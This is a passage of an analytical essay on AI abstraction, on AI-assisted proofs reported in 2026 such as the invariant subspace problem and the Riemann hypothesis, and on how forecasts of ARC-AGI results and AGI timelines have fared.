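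This is a serious problem for the claim that prediction produces understanding, but it doesn't show that large language models have the same fault. The network had only 109 million parameters and was trained only on orbits. Li and Webb's results suggest that shortcuts survive when training is this narrow. Finding Newton's law is also a very high standard, which even Kepler didn't meet.

### Does AGI need humanlike abstractions?

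Mitchell and her co-authors think AI will need human abstractions to work well with people. Many requests depend on human categories. Someone who tells an assistant to cancel this week's unimportant meetings hasn't defined "unimportant", and a rule that fits last week's cancellations, such as "meetings with fewer than four people", could cancel a meeting with a dying relative's doctor. People also need to predict where a system will go wrong, which is easier if it makes the kinds of mistakes they would make.

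The opposing answer is that abstractions only have to work on new cases. Chollet, for instance, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new tasks, whatever concepts it uses. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be an advantage in science, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences. A system would be more useful if it found better biological categories than the ones biologists use.

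To separate the two answers, researchers can build cases where the human rule and the model's rule give different results, and see which result is right. Li and Webb did this when they swapped the roles of the tokens. The ConceptARC study allows a rougher version, because each answer came with a rule. From the published percentages, one can work out how often a model's output was right with each type of rule, using text and Python:

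```
                     intended rule     unintended rule
o3                        96%                55%
Gemini 2.5 Pro            95%                54%
Claude Sonnet 4           77%                36%
```

Both types of rule fit all the examples, but the humanlike ones worked far more often on the test. Harder puzzles may explain part of the difference, since they could produce both stranger rules and more mistakes. The comparison is also partly circular, because people designed the puzzles and decided which answers were right. When people decide what counts as the same kind of case, an abstraction has to be close to theirs to generalise at all.

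Testing a model's formulas against nature is more neutral than comparing them with human concepts. The orbit network's formulas failed that test, so they were wrong, not just different from the ones people use. A strange formula that predicted the forces correctly in every solar system would have been a discovery.

ARC Prize's unfamiliar games fall in between. People invented them, but whether a player's theory of a game works depends on the game's rules. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play therefore shows that its abstractions carried over from one level to the next, whether or not a person would have chosen them. A harder test would keep a game's rules and change its whole appearance, or keep its appearance and change one rule, and then compare how quickly people and models notice.

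## Whether AI can form new concepts and handle open-ended work

In every ARC puzzle and game, somebody has already chosen the rule, and the solver only has to find it. But people also invent new concepts. Someone who knows only the counting numbers can't subtract three from two until somebody thinks of negative numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* uses this example to explain theory building, the mathematicians' term for developing concepts that show why a statement is true or false. Theory building is harder to test than puzzle-solving because nobody can write the answer key in advance.

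### Hassabis's 1911 test

In setting a standard for creativity, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind distinguishes solving a problem that someone has already defined from proposing a new theory, according to 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call it AGI, as The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports. At the time he thought AI tools did not generate scientific hypotheses of this calibre, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026).

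The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff year. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity. He had also pointed out that someone in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity is holding them to the floor or the lift is accelerating upwards, and worked out that gravity should therefore bend light. Mathematicians had developed a geometry of curved spaces. The main things missing were the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and the equations for how much matter curves them. In another version of the test, the training data stops at 1901 and the system has to come up with special relativity. It would then have to give up the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone, which underlies almost every physics text in its training data.

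Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's company, argues that language models can't take such a step. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Peirce illustrated them with a bag of beans:

```
rule:     all the beans from this bag are white
case:     these beans are from this bag
result:   these beans are white

deduction:   rule + case    ->  result
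induction:   case + result  ->  rule
abduction:   rule + result  ->  case
```

Abduction is guessing at an explanation. A doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles does this with a known rule, but Einstein had to invent the rule too. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to find the rule by induction, and couldn't deduce it because his deductions started from it. He thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, so a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out what follows from them, but it could not come up with the assumptions.

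This is a good argument that science takes more than finding patterns and proving theorems, but a less convincing one about what models can never do. GPT-6 Astra also guessed at hidden rules from a few observations when it formed theories of unfamiliar games, although those rules were much simpler than general relativity.

A different objection is that the test is too hard. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Elon Musk said the test defines superintelligence, because Einstein was an extreme exception among people.

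### Models that know only old texts

Researchers have started trying versions of the test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes two attempts, drawing on an article in Nature. In one, Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on texts from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of physical effects that people could already observe at that time, to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics or relativity.

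One of them was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Dim blue light can do this where bright red light can't, which makes sense if light comes in packets and each blue packet carries more energy. One of the model's outputs suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea. But the model didn't develop it, and it usually failed. Hla even gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. Mostly the model imitated the style of old physics texts.

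Nick Levine and colleagues set their model's training data cutoff at 1930, but found it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. Some old documents carry the wrong date, and others pick up later material when someone digitises them. A success on the 1911 test would be suspicious because a single misdated textbook could contain the answer.

A failure would be hard to interpret too. Much less text is available from before 1911 than from today, so a model trained only on that text may be bad at physics in general. Researchers could check this by giving it university physics exam questions from 1911. If it can't answer those, its failure to discover relativity would be weak evidence about its creativity.

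### The mathematics of 2026

Testing AI on unsolved problems avoids the risk of leaked answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but somebody already knew those answers. In 2026, AI also solved many problems that nobody had solved before.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called this a genuine conceptual advance. According to 张, he said the model had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than only searching by brute force, though it was still bringing together ideas from the existing literature. His opinion carries some weight because he has also worked on evidence of AI's limits, an experiment in which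 a network predicted orbits almost perfectly without finding Newton's law.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Its proof shows that a smoothly flowing fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or up to roughly 100 years of combined work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a stronger result on November 20. Using AI heavily, they showed that the same thing can happen with no outside force. How much people contributed to OpenAI's proof is in dispute. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI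 denies having seen that work.

People contributed least to the results that OpenAI released on October 6. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) describes solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

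A proof can be new because it combines known methods, builds an object that nobody had managed to build, or introduces a concept that other people go on to use. Mathematicians have already examined two of the year's later results closely enough to say something about which of these each result does.

### A counterexample built from small blocks

On December 2, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving every point of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a flat slice of the space whose points all stay within the slice when the operator moves them. For example, this operator shifts a list of three numbers one place to the right and puts a 0 in front:

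```
(a, b, c)  ->  (0, a, b)  ->  (0, 0, a)  ->  (0, 0, 0)
```

Lists that start with 0 still start with 0 after the shift, so they form an invariant subspace. The shift is nilpotent, which means that repeating it enough times turns every list into all zeros.

Any operator on a space with a finite number of dimensions has an invariant subspace, as long as the space uses complex numbers and has at least two dimensions. The question was whether this also holds in a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. (The problem covers only operators that stretch lengths by a limited factor, and slices that include their own limit points.)

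Claude proved that it doesn't hold, by building an operator with no invariant subspace except the zero point and the whole space. Chip's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) and CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) describe the method, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with nilpotent operators on spaces with finitely many dimensions.
2. Join copies of them into larger and larger spaces, using very small disturbances as the links.
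3. Take the limit of this sequence, which is an operator on a Hilbert space.
4. Suppose that the limit has an invariant subspace, and show that this leads to a contradiction.

Every operator in the sequence has an invariant subspace, because its space is finite-dimensional, yet the limit has none. The new part was designing the links so that this happens, using existing concepts. The overall plan wasn't new, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such operators decades earlier in Banach spaces, a broader family of spaces that may have no notion of angle. But in a 2023 preprint, Enflo argued that no such operator could exist in a Hilbert space, so Claude's result contradicted a leading expert's conclusion.

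Claude also had a specific starting point. CafeF reports that the idea came from a September 27 OpenAI manuscript that solved a weaker problem. Claude read it on November 5, and the proof was ready by November 14. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The audit also confirmed by computer that the proof is valid and that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a readable explanation.

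Some mathematicians aren't impressed when AI finds counterexamples. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that after AI found one to the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, Andrew Blumberg said this was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do. That counterexample is a set of formulas that anyone can check with ordinary algebra. The invariant subspace counterexample is harder to dismiss, because a program that tried one operator after another couldn't have recognised the right one without a proof ruling out infinitely many subspaces.

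### What was new in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 130 more. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Riemann stated it in 1859 as the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line.

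AI approached the full proof in steps, and the early ones combined known methods. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had combined results from several earlier papers to raise the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay away from the edge of the region where they can occur. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that this proof used many things people had "toyed with" but never put together.

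The full proof came on November 20 from Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts. The first, which is by far the hardest, shows that a weighted count of the primes can't rise too far above its expected value over certain long stretches. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would push the count above that limit, so there are no such zeros. The third rules out zeros to the left of the line, because a symmetry of the zeta function would give each one a mirror image on the right.

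The first part grew out of an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's trick was to count points by making each one a repeated zero of a polynomial:

```
a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats
if every point is a zero repeated 20 times:   at most 1,000 / 20 = 50 points
```

You can check whether a polynomial has a repeated zero by differentiating it. You can't differentiate a whole number in the same way, so the method doesn't carry over directly. In his announcement, Alpöge says he and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain could take the place of one repetition. Claude suggested that the number of lifts should be the square root of the number they were counting up to, which would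 mean 1,000 lifts for the primes below a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude had amazed him like this tens of times.

This was an analogy in Gentner's sense, because a chain of theta lifts plays the same role in the argument as a repeated zero, though the two look nothing alike. But Alpöge supplied much of the analogy. He writes that he already had a simplified version of the problem that combined two quite different ideas, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding real case. Claude then went beyond what he knew about some of the mathematics. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's October results, most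 of which took one prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains a concept that mathematicians will want to keep. It consists of about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said no human fully understands it. He also told Hindustan Times it was too early to tell how much of it was theory building and how much used existing techniques. Keating's first impression was that its ingredients were completely different from those of the October proof.

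People are making progress, with AI's help. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, but it relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, making it over 200 times shorter.

In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection. That would still count as forming an abstraction, since he and Claude had to see what two distant parts of number theory had in common.

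### Work that software can't grade

Mathematics gives AI an unusual advantage, because a proof checker can say whether an attempt has worked. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of success each time it tries a problem:

```
300 attempts, with a checker:              1 − 0.99³⁰⁰  ≈  95%
300 attempts, choosing one at random:                       1%
```

Cheaper and faster attempts help a lot on tasks where a checker can test the results, but make no difference on tasks without one. A checker also makes it possible to train a model on its successes. Most work has no comparable checker, and Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

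Epoch AI looked for this kind of weakness in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work, such as doing research and analysing a data centre, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed the data centre as well as a contractor would.

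On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the key findings. Picking out key findings is a kind of abstraction. Epoch's standard is demanding enough that a capable person in their first week there might not meet it either. But the two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the 17-point difference between them on the research tasks reflects something the index mostly doesn't measure.

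Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect changes in people and organisations to determine how quickly it has effects. Epoch's study supports their claim that a gap exists. It can't show that the gap is growing, because it covers only one moment, and models could be improving at both kinds of work but faster at one.

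#### Better graders and transfer from mathematics

One reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that developers can build better graders. A grader doesn't have to be as reliable as a proof checker to be useful. Mullainathan suggests judging an AI's scientific theories by how simple they are and how much they explain, as well as by how accurately they predict. Those criteria would have ruled out the orbit network's nonsensical formulas. In some sciences, experiments can serve as the grader, and research groups are already building systems in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out.

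Developers could use one model to grade another's open-ended work, but Epoch found that models rated their own output above better work by people. A model trained on such grades would get better at scoring well with a biased grader, so developers would need to correct the bias first, perhaps by regularly checking the graders against human experts.

Another reply is that skills learned in mathematics may transfer. A model that has learned to abandon bad approaches and check its own steps could do the same when it plans a project. Epoch's results suggest that these skills don't transfer reliably yet, since models still settled for their first attempts. But Fable's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra shows that models with similar benchmark results can differ a lot at open-ended work, so the weakness isn't a fixed property of language models.

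AI research could matter most, because much of it is easy to test. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should work on anything one can definitely test, including making AI better. If he is right, models that are good at checkable problems could find a training method that works on uncheckable ones. But someone would still have to judge open-ended results to tell whether the method had worked.

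### Two gaps for two kinds of AGI

The strongest version of the size claim, that AI can't form new abstractions at all, no longer fits the evidence. Models have formed at least small ones while solving problems that experts had been stuck on for decades. A weaker version still fits, because people chose the question in all the cases above, and no AI has yet produced a theory that changed which questions researchers in a field ask.

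How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Under Hassabis's definition, AI is not AGI until it can devise a theory like general relativity. That inability hardly matters for Legg's minimal AGI or the definition by Genewein and colleagues, because most people never devise such a theory either. Epoch's results are more relevant to those two definitions, because ordinary people do handle vague instructions and decide for themselves when their work is good enough. But Epoch tested specialist work, and the median person might score below both leading models on it.

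A system could also meet Hassabis's standard some time before anyone knew it. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first confirmed its prediction of how much the sun bends light in 1919, during an eclipse. Similarly, mathematicians find out how good a concept is by using it on other problems, and they have only just begun to read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

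## How forecasts of AI abstraction and AGI have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI for 2030, but the dates of many forecasts of smaller achievements have passed. Some of the most useful forecasts are about the puzzles and games that François Chollet designed to test abstraction, because both sceptics and optimists made predictions about them.

### Predictions about ARC-AGI

In February 2026, the month before ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet expected AI to master it in "about one year", according to a post quoted in a Hacker News thread started by intenex. He added that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted the benchmark directly, as he thought they had done with version 2. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on September 3, a little over five months after the release. Chollet wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated.

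Even this simple forecast is hard to score. Astra reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory settings, but the best score in ARC Prize's standard harness in December was 81.2%. By that measure, Chollet could still be right, because his year isn't up. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI targeted the games. In the same thread, the commenter iterateoften asked whether six months and a year are so different, which is a fair question about one casual estimate.

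ARC Prize was more clearly wrong to expect that AI would keep needing many more moves than people. It says brute-force programs still do, so its mistake was to expect the same of the best models.

People also made predictions about the first two versions. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. He thought a small, well-funded team could probably use the same model to beat typical online workers on version 1 within a year. Chollet was more pessimistic that month, saying on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that language models were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

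Chollet gave no date for that claim, so whether it was right depends on what he meant. If he meant models that answer without extended reasoning, he was right for a while, since The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5 scored 0% on version 2. The claim was wrong if "dead end" meant that ARC would need a different kind of AI, because the commercial models that later scored above 90% were language models with further training.

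The predictions that are specific enough to score came out as follows:

| Prediction | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024, Greenblatt: a year's work on GPT-4o would probably beat typical online workers on version 1 | OpenAI's o3 preview, with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, scored 75.7% six months later | Right |
| December 2024, Chollet: o3 might score below 30% on version 2 | About 3% | Right |
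| December 2025, ARC Prize: higher accuracy on version 2 was now mainly a matter of engineering | Above 90% by July 2026 | Probably right |
| February 2026, Chollet: version 3 would last about a year | 99.9% in September, with OpenAI's settings | Too slow |
| March 2026, ARC Prize: AI would keep needing more moves than people | Astra needed fewer on most levels | Wrong |
| July 2026, Alberto: the trend line would reach the top of version 3 by the end of the year | About two months later | Right, and early |

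The sceptics were good at predicting how hard the next test would be, but bad at predicting how long it would stay hard. Chollet and ARC Prize designed the tests, so they knew better than anyone what current models couldn't do, but this seems to have helped them less in judging how quickly companies would fix those weaknesses.

A broader sceptical claim is harder to judge. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall much faster, and scores on unfamiliar games jumped. But the companies were also improving the later stages of training, and nobody outside them can say how much of the jump came from pretraining.

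### Eighteen months of forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reports that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

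Many of the forecasts come from a forecasting panel called LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
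| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most people: none yet | None yet |

On both of the tests in the first two rows, Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel and still far too low. He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it is a doubling, and three more doublings would give a very different result from three more steps of two points:

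```
adding 2 points each time:    2%   4%   6%    8%   10%
doubling each time:           2%   4%   8%   16%   32%
```

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that. This is evidence against a strong version of the forecast claim, at least for benchmark scores about a year ahead, because someone with no basis for a forecast couldn't improve it by correcting an error in the method.

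#### Which forecasts got scored

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and many were his own. The panel also needed questions with numerical answers, which favours benchmarks and revenue, both of which companies work hard to raise. The cautious forecast was right on GDP and employment, the broadest question in the table.

The misses aren't independent either, because nearly all of them would follow from the mistake of expecting the faster progress of 2024 to slow down. If ten forecasters make the same wrong assumption on five questions, their 50 errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

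Predictions for 2025 alone give a different impression. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several optimistic ones that did not come true in time. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that AGI would arrive by the end of that year, defining AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025.

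Earlier forecasts also included many optimistic errors. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. An analyst who corrected for the optimism of the first few decades of AGI forecasts would have done badly in 2025.

Whether forecasts turn out too fast or too slow also depends on what people are forecasting. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, and that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that AI fell well short of the scenario on OpenAI's real research tasks, and that the gap was growing.

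Both accounts can be right. Most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, while people who used those scores to forecast real work overestimated how well the skills would transfer. AGI is more like real work than like a benchmark, so AI's record of exceeding benchmark forecasts doesn't show that AGI will also arrive earlier than forecast.

### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys avoid some of this selection because many people answer the same questions. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result is a useful record of opinion at the time, but the association didn't ask when AGI would arrive. Later events also can't easily prove the majority right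 or wrong, because developers have since both scaled up their models and changed how they train them.

In a larger survey in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The wording changed the date by 69 years, so the forecasts can't be based on a firm idea of when AGI will come.

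The newest large survey, from December 2024, covered over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof.

Marking forecasts only as true or false hides how far off they were. McLau's prediction failed because no model solved such a problem in 2025, but an OpenAI model did so about eight months after his deadline. The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

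Todd's forecast was no better than the researchers'. He had put the chance by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### Current dates for AGI

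Several people have published new forecasts since the mathematical results of 2026. Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Dwarkesh Patel had expected earlier in the year that superintelligence would take at least most of a decade, but he announced that he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a slower forecast on Patel's podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026).

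In August 2025 Chollet shortened his AGI forecast from ten years to five because models had begun to adapt to new problems during a test, according to eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which retells a report by The Decoder, says that he brought it forward again after Astra but gives no new date. When he said progress was twice as fast as expected, he meant progress on the benchmark, so the remark doesn't justify halving his AGI forecast.

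| Person | What has to arrive | Forecast | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with every human cognitive ability, including the rarest | 2028 to 2029 | October 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| François Chollet | AI that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | About 2030, then earlier | August 2025 and September 2026 |
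| Gary Marcus | The same as Hassabis | Not this decade | Mid-2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | November 2026 |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would have an earlier date for AGI than anyone in the table. Live Science reports that he said at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model that created AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition or test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one.

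The forecasts disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Legg's date is the earliest in the table, but it is for minimal AGI, and he expects full AGI three to six years later. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, which is later than Hassabis's date for something even more demanding. Erdil's median is 2040, but he gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

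Marcus and Hassabis are the best pair to compare because Marcus says he shares Hassabis's definition of AGI, so they disagree about AI rather than about what the term means. But Marcus's forecast of "not this decade" sets no upper limit, so their forecasts could be two years apart or 50.

Hassabis's own dates have moved a long way:

```
January 2026:        5 to 10 years         2031 to 2036
late spring 2026:    2030, give or take 1  2029 to 2031
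October 2026:        2 to 3 years          2028 to 2029
```

The middle of his range moved more than four years earlier in nine months. One revision like this can be a sensible response to news, but a series in the same direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly, because anyone who expects next month's evidence to bring the date forward should bring it forward now. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thinks, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that people who shortened their forecasts in November 2026 after METR's investigation of Anthropic should have made many of those changes months earlier.

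Mowshowitz also warns against overcorrecting. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and advises people to prepare both for that and for a longer wait.

### Unforeseeable or only uncertain?

Disagreement among forecasters, even over a range from now to 2040 and beyond, is a poor test of whether something is foreseeable. Everyone agrees that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but nobody can predict the toss. Most of the LEAP panel roughly agreed on the length of task that AI would manage by the end of 2026, and they were wrong. When forecasters disagree, some of them must be badly wrong, but one of them may still have good reasons.

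Some events are uncertain because of chance that no amount of knowledge would remove, and others only because forecasters lack skill or information. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses how to tell them apart. A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film revenues, which might mean that the models were already close to the limit of what can be predicted. But the essay points out that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams even. It gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will far outperform the best human forecasters, which would mean that much of what looks like chance today is a lack of skill.

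Nobody knows how much of the uncertainty about AGI better forecasting could remove. If David Deutsch is right that future ideas can't be predicted, most of it would remain. But a better forecaster would have avoided Todd's mistakes about growth rates.

The usual way to check stated probabilities is calibration, which compares them with how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and about seven happen, the forecaster is well calibrated. If all ten happen, the forecaster was too cautious, and listeners should treat the next "70%" as a higher probability.

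Nobody can measure calibration on AGI itself, because it arrives only once. If 2028 begins without minimal AGI, Legg won't have been refuted, since he gave that outcome a 35% chance. So people have to judge AGI forecasters by their record on other questions, and that record is useful only if the errors follow a pattern. Here are two imaginary forecasters who each predicted how many months four events would take:

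```
                      FIRST FORECASTER        SECOND FORECASTER
                      predicted   actual      predicted   actual
event 1                  10          5           10         20
event 2                  20         11           20         10
event 3                  30         14           30         90
event 4                  40         21           40         13

next prediction:         24                      24
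corrected:               about 12                anywhere from 8 to 72
```

The first forecaster is always wrong but very useful, because halving each prediction gives nearly the right answer. The second is too early as often as too late, so no correction helps.

The recent record on AI lies between the two. The misses on abilities mostly went in one direction, but their size varied enormously:

```

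expected     actual       actual / expected
version 3 of ARC-AGI (Chollet)          12 months    5-7 months   about 0.5
3-hour tasks at 80% (LEAP panel)        16 months    8 months     0.5
famous maths problem (2024 survey)      29 years     21 months    0.06
```

If somebody expects AGI in ten years, applying the first two ratios would shorten the wait to five years, and applying the last would shorten it to about seven months. The correction would also be wrong for people who have already made it. Patel's 2030 forecast takes the surprises of 2026 into account, so halving the wait again would count them twice. If the data on real research tasks are a better guide than benchmarks, the correction should make forecasts later instead.

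The record therefore supports a limited kind of forecasting. People who extended the recent rate of progress on measurable abilities did reasonably well a year or so ahead, and they could find and fix their main error. But they have no scored forecasts of events like the arrival of AGI, and they don't agree on what would count as its arrival.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage gets round part of this problem by fixing the tasks and the deadline in advance. In late 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks, with a panel of judges to decide the outcome. AI has to be able to:

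1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately
2. read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
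6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries that change a field and could win a Nobel Prize
10. turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

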